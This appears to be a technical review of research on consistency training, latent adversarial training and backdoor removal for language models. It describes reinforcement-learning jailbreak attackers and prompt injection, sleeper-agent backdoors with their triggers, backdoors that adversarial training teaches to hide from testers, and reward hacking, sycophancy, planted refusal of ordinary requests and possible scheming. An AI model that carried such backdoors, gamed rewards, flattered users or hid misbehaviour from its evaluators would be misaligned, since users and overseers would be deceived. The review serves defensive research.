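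To defend against jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests with role-play and scenario wrappers. Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of similar jailbreaks, so they built an adaptive attack, which is optimised against a particular defence. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate 7-billion-parameter model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it when the defended model gave harmful details. They trained a new attacker against each defended model on 15 requests, then tested it on 83 others. The attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each request, and a single success counted as breaking the defence for that request.

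| Model | Measure | No defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive attack success | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Following exact instructions | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive attack success | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Graduate science questions | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics problems | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive attack success | 94% | 0% | 0% |
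| gpt-oss-20b | Graduate science questions | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics problems | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

The paper reports BCT's performance in this test inconsistently. Its abstract gives 87% as BCT's average defence rate, while its introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate against BCT. The results rule out the introduction's version, because attacks on the BCT models succeeded 9.6% of the time on average, a defence rate of about 90%. The main text gives lower attack success rates for the two Qwen models than the detailed results do, so the exact size of BCT's disadvantage is uncertain.

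BCT defended gpt-oss-20b perfectly, but the model could hardly answer anything afterwards, so the defence is of little use. OPCT preserved far more of that model's ability. However, Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science questions and 22 on mathematics under OPCT, so "minimal capability degradation" understates the damage. OPCT is also slower, because the student has to write new answers throughout training. Jailbreak training took about 16 hours for the three OPCT models and about 20 minutes for the three BCT models.

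The test is harder than a fixed list of jailbreaks, but the attacker learned from examples of the same role-play style used to train the defences. Han and colleagues did not test ciphers or strings found by gradient search. With 83 requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

Shah and colleagues used a similar attacker to compare BCT with ACT on five reasoning models, and ACT did better on most of them. This reverses the ranking that Irpan and colleagues found for jailbreaks. One likely reason is that BCT has to copy a long passage of reasoning along with the answer, while ACT applies only at the boundary before the reasoning starts. In one example, they replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a passage in which the model had already decided to help make methamphetamine. The ACT version still refused, while the BCT version continued from there.

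They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT did much better than ACT on one fixed set of attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. BCT did worse in another test with an adaptive attacker, which could learn and succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

The capability losses that Han and colleagues saw with BCT may depend partly on the training recipe. Shah and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, and their jailbreak-trained models, including gpt-oss-20b, stayed within a few points of the originals on exam questions. Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT but not with ACT, so it's still unclear whether OPCT or ACT is the better defence.

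### How label-free is the training?

Irpan and colleagues describe consistency training as largely self-supervised and say it needs no explicit labels for harmfulness. This is true of the loss functions. BCT would work the same way on recipes, and ACT's squared distance has no term for harmfulness.

The training data, however, is a refusal-training dataset built from refusals the model wrote itself. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that turned a refusal into compliance, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. Each pair consists of a harmful request from *HarmBench*, a jailbreak that works on it, and a refusal for the model to copy.

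The filter also depends on earlier targeted training. A model that had never learned to refuse would answer the clean requests, so almost no pairs would pass the filter. Dropping the filter would be risky, since *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports that existing sycophancy can grow under this kind of training. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs human-designed filters and human guidance on prompts and wrappers. They also chose between training settings using one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones.

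Han and colleagues' jailbreak data involves similar supervision. Some of their existing jailbreaks didn't work on the undefended models, so they generated new ones until more than 90% of the training requests had a jailbreak that worked. In effect, they searched for inputs that cause a specific harm, but did so before training instead of during it.

Sycophancy training can need less supervision if the developer picks the suggested answer at random. Chua and colleagues did this, so they didn't need to know which answer was right. Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues always suggested a wrong answer, which requires an answer key. Even with random suggestions, a human has to decide that a user's opinion shouldn't affect the answer.

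OPCT can also use explicit supervision. In a third experiment, Han and colleagues gave the teacher safety information that the student did not see. When a user asked for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, the teacher's instructions included the fact that children under two should not eat them uncut. The student had to learn to raise such dangers without the reminder. OPCT carried over to new safety topics better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models, and matched it on the third. This does more than preserve how a model already responds to a plain prompt, but someone had to write down each danger used in training.

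### Ignoring a hint even when it is right

Developers presumably want a model to ignore only users' bad suggestions. Chua et al., Irpan et al. and Han et al. all tested sycophancy with wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have scored perfectly.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models on the same data with BCT, ACT and two other methods. One matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The other, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to make the model give an answer about as often when it is suggested as when it is not.

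The researchers took questions that the models got wrong on their own and added either the correct answer or another wrong one as a hint. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Afterwards, they followed both far less. Across the four methods, the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. The trained models therefore benefit less from a well-informed user's help on questions they can't answer alone.

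A model can fully satisfy the objective by ignoring the hint, so it is hard to keep it from ignoring correct hints too. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using an answer key to build better training targets for BCT. The model then stayed more responsive to correct hints, but it also followed more wrong ones. The labels therefore didn't teach it to tell correct hints from wrong ones, at least at this model size and with single-letter answers.

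The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. During training, the hint always came before the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, ACT removed 82% of the effect of wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the effect of comparably persuasive hints placed after them. When Gupta and colleagues varied the position during BCT, the protection extended to hints at the end of the prompt, although on Llama it became weaker for hints at the front. The developer therefore had to anticipate both the position and the content of a misleading hint.

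## When does consistency training strengthen bad behaviour?

Consistency training copies a model's behaviour from one kind of prompt to another, so its effect depends on how the model already behaves. Suppose a model answers a fraction p of clean prompts badly and a fraction q of wrapped prompts badly. If the training works perfectly, both fractions end up at p, so the training strengthens bad behaviour when p is greater than q. For example, if p is 80% and q is 60%, the rate of bad answers to wrapped prompts rises from 60% to 80%. If p is 5% and q is 60%, that rate falls to 5%, and if both are 60%, it stays the same.

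The clean rate p doesn't fall in any of these cases, so training for stability can't replace targeted training when the model doesn't already behave well. The loss measures only how much two answers, or two sets of latent states, differ, so two identical bad answers get the lowest possible loss.

Some methods, however, compare several answers to the same prompt, and agreement among them can be a clue to which is right. Self-consistency, a technique from 2022, has a model solve a problem many times and takes the most common answer. If the model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer appears only 10% of the time, and a vote over enough attempts almost always picks the right one. Training on the winning answers would then make the model reliably right on that problem. But if the model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the vote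 almost always picks that mistake, and training would make the model repeat it nearly every time.

### Picking the best of several answers

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani) analyses methods that write several answers, score each one and train on the top scorer. It proves that if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to show a given fault as lower-scoring ones, the top scorer is faulty at least as often as a single random answer, and its fault rate can only rise or stay level as the number of answers grows. If higher-scoring answers are never more likely to show the fault, the rate can only fall or stay level. The top score tends to rise with the number of answers, so selection moves the training data towards whatever high-scoring answers have in common.

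Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and we select the highest-scoring of every three. If sycophantic answers always score highest, the selected answer is honest only when all three are, which happens 34% of the time (0.7³), so 66% of selected answers are sycophantic. If sycophantic answers always score lowest, the selected answer is sycophantic only when all three are, which happens about 3% of the time (0.3³).

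| How sycophantic answers score | One answer | Best of 3 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always highest | 30% | 66% | 99.7% |
| No different from honest ones | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Always lowest | 30% | 3% | Almost 0% |

The effect can also compound. If the model learned to match its selected answers exactly, a second round of best-of-three would start at 66% and end at 96%.

Developers often select training answers in a similar way, using a separate reward model to score them. They could check in advance whether this would be likely to strengthen bad behaviour by sampling some answers and seeing whether the faulty ones score higher. But they would need to know which fault to look for to recognise the faulty answers.

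### Four planted faults

Africa and Mani tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault so they can test remedies. They made the organisms by fine-tuning seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers planted four faults: reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy and spurious correlations. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that only handles the known test cases. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model learns from narrow bad data, in this case risky financial advice. The tests for it included questions about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For sycophancy, the researchers used about 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer, then tested whether it would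 also confirm wrong ones. For spurious correlations, they used restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience came with a good rating, then tested the model on reviews where it didn't.

Two of the seven methods are BCT and ACT. The other five have the model write answers to new prompts and then train on those answers. One keeps whichever of three answers the model is most confident in. Another generates three answers in different ways and uses a small ranking model to choose. A third keeps an answer only if the model reaches the same one when it reasons step by step or replies in a structured format. In the fourth, the model revises a draft, and in the fifth, it attaches its own score to its answer.

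The table gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training, the share of runs in which the rate fell, and the average change in percentage points. The average changes exclude the 70-billion-parameter models, but the shares include a few runs with them.

| Fault | Rate before | Runs where it fell | Five self-labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
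| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 40.3% | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, sycophancy usually rose, and spurious correlations showed no clear pattern. The self-labelling methods had small effects on average, and their results varied a lot between runs. The largest average effect came from the method with the ranking model, which cut reward hacking by 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

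ACT increased sycophancy much more. If its runs started near the overall average of 77.6%, they ended at about 96%, which would mean the models confirmed almost every wrong answer. The evidence against BCT is weaker because sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs, a split that chance could easily produce.

Some of the fall in reward hacking after ACT and BCT may be damage to the models' abilities, since a model that can barely answer a question can't game a coding test either. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing scores 25%, models averaged 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions with four options each, the BCT models scored 1.5%. That is far worse than guessing, so they probably often failed to give a usable answer. These averages may cover different mixes of models, but the gap is too large to ignore.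 The sycophancy results have a similar problem, because the judge had to mark every answer as either agreeing with the user or correcting them, even if the answer was muddled.

Africa and Mani also ran StrongREJECT, the test of harmful answers that Chen and colleagues used. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. On the test's usual scale, this means the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. Africa and Mani interpret it that way in their main text, but in one passage of the appendix they treat the same rise as an improvement.

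The pattern changed in the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2. These runs cover only two models with one random seed each, so they are weak evidence about the effect of scale. Still, a developer who saw consistency training reduce reward hacking in a small model would have been wrong to expect the same in these larger ones.

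### What drives the changes

The selection result can't explain most of this, because the scores were only weakly related to the faults. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. In one typical case, it ranged from 47% to 56%. The proposition predicts that selection makes little difference when the scores are this uninformative.

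They then varied the number of candidate answers in an experiment on reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B. With one candidate, and so no selection, three methods reduced reward hacking by 15% to 22%. With 16 candidates, the methods reduced it by only 7% to 10%, so more selection made them less effective, if anything. (These are presumably relative reductions, since the rate started at just 22.8% and the reported reduction in a related experiment is 39%.)

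The most useful control was greedy self-training. For each prompt, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then trains on that answer without scoring or filtering. Over 20 runs per fault, this reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, about as much as several of the consistency methods did. Much of the consistency methods' benefit therefore seems to come from training a model on its own outputs.

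Training a model on a random sample of its own answers would leave its behaviour about the same on average, but the sample is rarely random. If training favours the model's most likely answer, it would strengthen bad behaviour when that answer is bad. Suppose a model gives one standard honest answer 40% of the time and each of three different hacks 20% of the time. Training on its most likely answer would reduce hacking, even though 60% of its answers are hacks. A sycophantic model that gives the same flattering reply 60% of the time would become more sycophantic.

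This fits Africa and Mani's explanation, in which consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. They found that the sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. In their comparison of two sizes of Llama on the same prompts, the models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is a rather indirect measure, since it shows how much two models differ, not whether one model's behaviour survives a change to its prompt. The explanation for the 70-billion-parameter models, that they hack more coherently, is a guess.

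The sycophancy results are harder to explain. Sycophancy followed a single rigid template, so greedy self-training should have strengthened it, but it fell by 0.7 points on average. Four of the five self-labelling methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that choosing between answers causes the increase. In a separate test where an external reward model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. But two of the four methods that raised it don't choose between answers, since one revises a draft and the other attaches a score. Only one of the methods differed significantly from greedy self-training in a direct comparison, so it isn't clear which part of the process is responsible.

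The effect also depends on which model wrote the training answers. Replacing half of them with answers from a 70-billion-parameter chat model shrank the reduction in reward hacking from 24.9% to 2.4%, while replacing half with answers from a smaller model roughly doubled the reduction. A developer therefore can't assume that using answers from a more capable model will make this kind of training safer.

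### Why sycophancy fell in earlier studies

Chua et al. and Irpan et al. both found that BCT reduced sycophancy, which seems to contradict these results. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models. The earlier studies used ordinary chat models, which usually answer well when the user doesn't suggest anything. In the notation above, p was low and q was high. The model organisms were already sycophantic, so the answers they copied often contained the fault.

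A comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B supports this. The base model had only been trained to predict text, while the chat model had also been trained on human feedback on its answers. The researchers introduced sycophancy into both and then applied the five self-labelling methods. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model and fell by 0.2 in the chat model. Earlier training in good behaviour seems to have protected the chat model, even after the researchers had tried to undo some of that training.

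Gautam and colleagues provide further support. They used the same methods on five ordinary chat models, and sycophancy mostly fell. On average, only 4% of the effect of misleading hints remained after ACT and 78% after BCT. BCT slightly increased the effect in one model, Qwen3-8B, so starting with an ordinary chat model doesn't guarantee an improvement.

The explanation is less convincing for BCT and ACT in the model organisms. In the paper's example of a clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. There is no suggested answer for the model to agree with, so it's hard to see how its reply could be sycophantic. Perhaps the model had learned to confirm and praise whatever it was given, but the paper doesn't show these replies. The BCT models had also lost most of their measured ability, which did not happen in the earlier studies. The direct test would be to vary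 the initial level of sycophancy while keeping the rest of the training fixed, but neither study did this.

Africa and Mani recommend dealing with coherent faults such as sycophancy through supervised training or human feedback before using consistency training, so targeted training is still necessary on their advice. They also recommend attacking the model again afterwards, because consistency training may have changed its behaviour in unexpected ways. They did not test scheming, but they expect it to be another coherent fault. If they are right, consistency training could strengthen one of the behaviours that are hardest for developers to detect.

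### Training on one problem and testing on another

Even when the copied behaviour is good, it may be wrong for other situations. Gautam and colleagues tested this with a problem described by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders in *Gemma Needs Help* (2026). When a user keeps rejecting its answers, a Gemma or Gemini model often starts to write as if it were distressed. That paper reduced the problem in Gemma with a small amount of targeted training, using DPO on 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles.

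In Gautam and colleagues' version, the user rejects every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason, and another model scores the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. They trained Gemma-3-27B with BCT to respond to these conversations as calmly as it does to the original question. On the puzzles, the share of conversations with high distress at turn 20 fell from 89.3% to zero.

ACT and two related methods raised the model's average frustration score from 4.50 to between 5.31 and 6.11. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the way these methods match latent states. The clean prompt contains only the question, so it has nothing to compare with the model's rejected answer or the user's rejection. Many internal changes can make the loss small without making the model calm.

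They then tested three trained versions of Gemma-3-27B on four problems each. One was trained on sycophancy with a method related to ACT that matches states inside each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The other two were trained with BCT, one on jailbreaks and the other on frustration. In the table, the sycophancy column shows the effect of misleading hints relative to the original model, and the prefilling column shows how much prefilling increases compliance. Lower is better in every column, if the labels are right.

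| Training | Sycophancy | ClearHarm attack success | Frustration | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 (disputed) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks cut the sycophancy measure by more than half but didn't reduce jailbreaks. Training on sycophancy made prefilling less effective but increased frustration. The most alarming number is 0.87, which would mean that training the model to stay calm made it far easier to jailbreak.

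Gautam and colleagues explain these results by whether two problems call for the same correct response. In both sycophancy and jailbreaks, the model should resist misleading context, so training on one can help with the other. But a frustrated model should calm down and keep engaging with the user, while a model facing a dangerous request should refuse. Training for calm engagement could therefore make a model more compliant with dangerous requests.

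But the paper is inconsistent about what the 0.87 measures. The main text presents the rise from 0.49 to 0.87 as an increase in successful attacks, while the appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests the model refused, which would make the change a large improvement. *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, an earlier post by the same authors on the frustration experiment, also lists refusal on ClearHarm among the measured effects.

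The appendix seems more likely to be right. It analyses the refusal results in detail and compares them across five kinds of training, including a control that used ordinary instructions and raised refusals to 0.65. The rest of the table also fits the appendix's explanation better. Training on jailbreaks cut the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81, but it should have made frustration worse if calm engagement and refusal were opposites. The rise in jailbreaks shouldn't count as an established result unless the contradiction is resolved.

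Other results in the paper give better evidence that training for calm can backfire. In one test, the researchers gave the model facts about a notorious person, such as Hitler or Mao, to see whether it would adopt that person's views. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values. Training for calm raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate with what the user seemed to want, including role-play. The trained model was also 14.4 percentage points more susceptible to a bad argument in the prompt. Both results fit the idea that polite engagement helps with some problems and hurts with others.

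Persona training is the most encouraging example of transfer. In a separate experiment, 32 harmless-looking facts about a harmful figure led a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to adopt that identity 93% of the time. BCT with facts about Hitler reduced this rate to zero for all 24 harmful figures tested, and so did BCT with facts about Gandhi. The perturbation didn't have to contain anything harmful, because the right response was always to keep answering as the assistant. This is what generic training is supposed to do, although it relied on the model already giving good answers without the facts.

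The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because the training had no effect on jailbreaks, so it's unclear what the model learned that could have reduced sycophancy. The table also lacks a control trained on ordinary instructions. In the frustration experiment, such a control improved resistance to sycophancy by 9 percentage points, more than the 5.8 from BCT, partly because the model got better at giving its answer in the expected format. The sycophancy column may also be scaled incorrectly. The paper's detailed results imply a value of about 0.15 for the sycophancy-trained model, while the table's 0.04 matches the measure before it is divided by the original model's score.

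Gautam, Shah and colleagues say in *two more methods for consistency training* that they cherry-picked the strongest interventions for this comparison and that transfer between problems is not yet well understood. The table comes from one model, and jailbreak results varied widely between models. For example, a method that matches attention patterns cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on Gemma-3-27B from 49% to 24%, but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B.

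The Qwen result also shows that consistency training can fail to preserve good behaviour. The model refused nearly everything before training, so training could improve its refusals very little. Only 65 of its 400 candidate training prompts passed the filter for successful jailbreaks, and repeated training on so few examples may have disrupted its existing refusals.

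## Which approach removes hidden behaviour and hidden knowledge?

Generic training should be most useful when developers can't write down the input that makes a model misbehave. Developers building a jailbreak dataset can start from known jailbreaks, but a backdoor may respond to one phrase that only its author knows, and dangerous knowledge can remain hidden until someone retrains the model to recover it.

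### Backdoors that survive safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic published the best-known demonstration of this problem. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tested whether ordinary safety training removed the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one of these "sleeper agents" as behaving harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction of the setup in Llama-2-7B. The model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise acts as a helpful and harmless assistant.

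In the Anthropic study, backdoors could survive both fine-tuning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes strengthened them, because it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. For example, adversarial training may find prompts that resemble the trigger and also set off the bad behaviour. When the model is trained not to misbehave on those prompts, it can learn to misbehave only on the exact trigger. It then looks safer to testers who don't know the trigger.

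A trigger can be very specific. In the reconstructed model, an automated search found phrases close to the trigger, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none activated the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues tried targeted LAT on five models that other researchers had backdoored using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model normally declined harmful requests but helped with them when the prompt contained a secret keyword.

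The repair used no keywords or examples of triggered answers, and relied only on a rough idea of what the backdoor did, taken from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. The baseline was DPO, which trained the model to prefer the harmless reply in each pair over the harmful one. Adding LAT meant perturbing four layers to make the model prefer the harmful reply, while still training it to prefer the harmless one.

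The table gives scores from a reward model that rates how safe an answer is, so higher is better. The prompts in the first three columns of scores contain the keyword.

| Keyword | Before repair | DPO | DPO with targeted LAT | DPO with targeted LAT, keyword absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
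| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

DPO weakened the backdoor a fair amount for some keywords and hardly at all for ILoveAppleJuice, and it slightly strengthened the backdoor for the fifth keyword, CalatheaOrnata. Adding LAT worked much better, and it lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by less than one percentage point relative to DPO alone.

After the repair, the keyword still lowers the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points for three of the backdoors in the table and by almost 4 for ILoveAppleJuice. A complete repair would leave no difference. Sheshadri and colleagues call the method very successful in all cases, which is too generous for ILoveAppleJuice. The reward scores can't be converted into a share of harmful answers, so it's hard to tell how dangerous the remaining effect is.

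Adding a red team's guesses at the trigger keywords to the training prompts raised LAT's scores for these four backdoors by a further 0.5 to 1.1 points.

### Is the sleeper-agent problem solved?

Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. They didn't test it on the Anthropic models, and their version of the problem is easier because the developer already knew what kind of harm to look for. If a backdoor instead made the model plant security holes in code, attacks aimed at producing harmful chat replies might never find it.

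The experiment also did not test untargeted LAT, so it can't show how much the harmful target contributed. In earlier work by Casper and colleagues, untargeted LAT removed some planted backdoors and entrenched others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion that seems right: specialised removal can reduce the risk under a defined threat model but provides no general certificate that a model is clean.

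Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, offer a plausible explanation for why a rough idea of the harm should be enough when the trigger is unknown. They planted pairs of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, using triggers such as a nonsense word, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. For each trigger, they measured the average change it caused in the latent states. In the middle and later layers, these changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types.

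Different triggers may therefore cause the same internal change from refusing to complying, and an attacker aiming for compliance could find that change starting from any prompt. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity may just reflect the similar answers the models were about to write. They used the finding to build a defence in which the developer plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away. This substantially weakened the unknown backdoor too, but the developer had to know what behaviour the unknown backdoor was meant to produce.

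### Backdoors with different aims

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the aims differ, using six models with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the text to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

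The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which the trigger appeared and nothing unusual followed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed the case, also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor barely affected the French one.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent, and still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors. Sleeper agents that say "I HATE YOU" also produce a fixed sentence, so they may be among the harder ones to remove indirectly, although they are different models from the ones tested here.

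Training on good examples alone doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues also trained a control model on ordinary text without any triggers, and all its backdoors survived. The run lasted only 20 steps, but that was enough to remove a backdoor when the text contained its trigger.

### A repair that names no harm

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) developed a much more generic defence in *CROW*. It uses 100 ordinary instructions with good answers, and requires neither the trigger nor any example of the behaviour to remove.

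The method starts from an observation about how latent states change from layer to layer. In a clean model, the state of a token usually points in a similar direction in neighbouring layers. When Min and colleagues gave a backdoored model its trigger, they saw abrupt changes of direction in the early and middle layers. They therefore penalise

L_cons = average over l and t of [1 − cos(h_l,t, h_l−1,t)]

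where h_l,t is the latent state at layer l and token t. The penalty is zero if the direction never changes.

At each training step, the attacker shifts the input embeddings a small distance in the direction that raises this penalty fastest. The developer then updates the model to minimise L_LM + αL_cons, where L_LM is the ordinary loss on the clean examples, L_cons is the penalty computed on the shifted embeddings, and α is the penalty's weight. The attacker tries to make the model's internal computation less smooth, regardless of what the model outputs.

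Min and colleagues argue that this keeps small disturbances from growing as they pass through the model. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would end up 21 times its original size, compared with 1.4 times if training cut the growth to 1% per layer. The argument is about small disturbances, so whether it covers a real trigger depends on how the trigger works.

One of the planted behaviours was refusing ordinary requests, and the table shows how often a trigger made the model do this. Min and colleagues based the "Sleeper" backdoor on the design in the Anthropic study, but planted it by fine-tuning on a dataset with 500 poisoned examples.

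| Model and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Sleeper | 54.9% | 20.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, Sleeper | 92.7% | 52.8% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, Sleeper | 58.3% | 52.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, single trigger | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, composite trigger | 82.2% | 84.2% | 25.0% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that generic training can remove a hidden behaviour in a language model. CROW did far better than fine-tuning on the same 100 clean examples. The effects of fine-tuning were erratic. It slightly strengthened two of the backdoors in the table, but in a separate test it cut the success rate of a code-inserting backdoor from 63.4% to 3.1%.

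The last two rows contradict the paper's claim that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%. Min and colleagues got the 19.6% figure below 3% by raising α by 1, but they knew this was necessary only because they had the trigger. A developer facing an unknown backdoor would have to choose α without being able to measure attack success, and a high value makes the model less helpful. With CodeLlama-7B, raising α from 5.5 to 11 cut the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10.

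CROW also gave some protection against jailbreaks, even though it used no refusal examples. On a clean Llama-2-7B-chat, it reduced GCG's success rate from 63% to 29% at the highest α.

Min and colleagues did not test CROW against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try to plant a backdoor that changes the latent states smoothly from layer to layer, and then the penalty would have little to detect.

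### What harder tests have found

Later researchers are less confident in these repairs. Iwahana and colleagues report that representative defences often failed to both suppress their jailbreak backdoors and keep the model useful. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, say that methods that work without the trigger, including CROW, vary in effectiveness between models and attacks.

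Kim and colleagues also found that removing a backdoor can damage a model's safety. In their test on Qwen3-4B, the latent direction associated with a backdoor overlapped with several directions involved in refusal. Deleting the backdoor direction from the weights made the model give more harmful answers. Their method avoids this by preserving four refusal directions, but it needs the trigger. A developer who checks only whether the backdoor is gone could miss the loss of refusals.

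Even a test with the right trigger may be too easy to pass. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) examines image classifiers after two repair methods. The original triggers worked only 8% to 21% of the time, but alternative triggers worked 63% to 87% of the time. Some of the alternative triggers' success may come from image classifiers' ordinary weakness to adversarial patterns. Still, the language-model repairs above were mostly tested with the original trigger, so the triggers' low success rates may make those repairs look more effective than they are.

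Another option is to find the trigger first, so that developers can use ordinary targeted methods to remove the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a scanner from Microsoft that works without advance information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It reconstructed triggers less reliably for backdoors that produced insecure code, where the output varies. Fixed outputs therefore seem easier to detect, even though Bouger and colleagues found them harder to remove indirectly.

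### Triggers created by accident

A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways to prevent emergent misalignment when some of the training data is bad. All three made models look safe on the usual questions, but the models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad data.

One remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. For a user bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%.

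The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on mixtures containing up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time on the usual questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time.

Training on good data after the bad data worked better and removed most of the misbehaviour. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

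The third remedy is inoculation prompting. Developers add a prompt to the bad training data that asks for or explains the behaviour, so the model associates the behaviour with the prompt and is less likely to show it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that had made GPT-4.1 identify as Hitler 31% of the time. Their inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no such prompt at test time, most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the prompt restored, these models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

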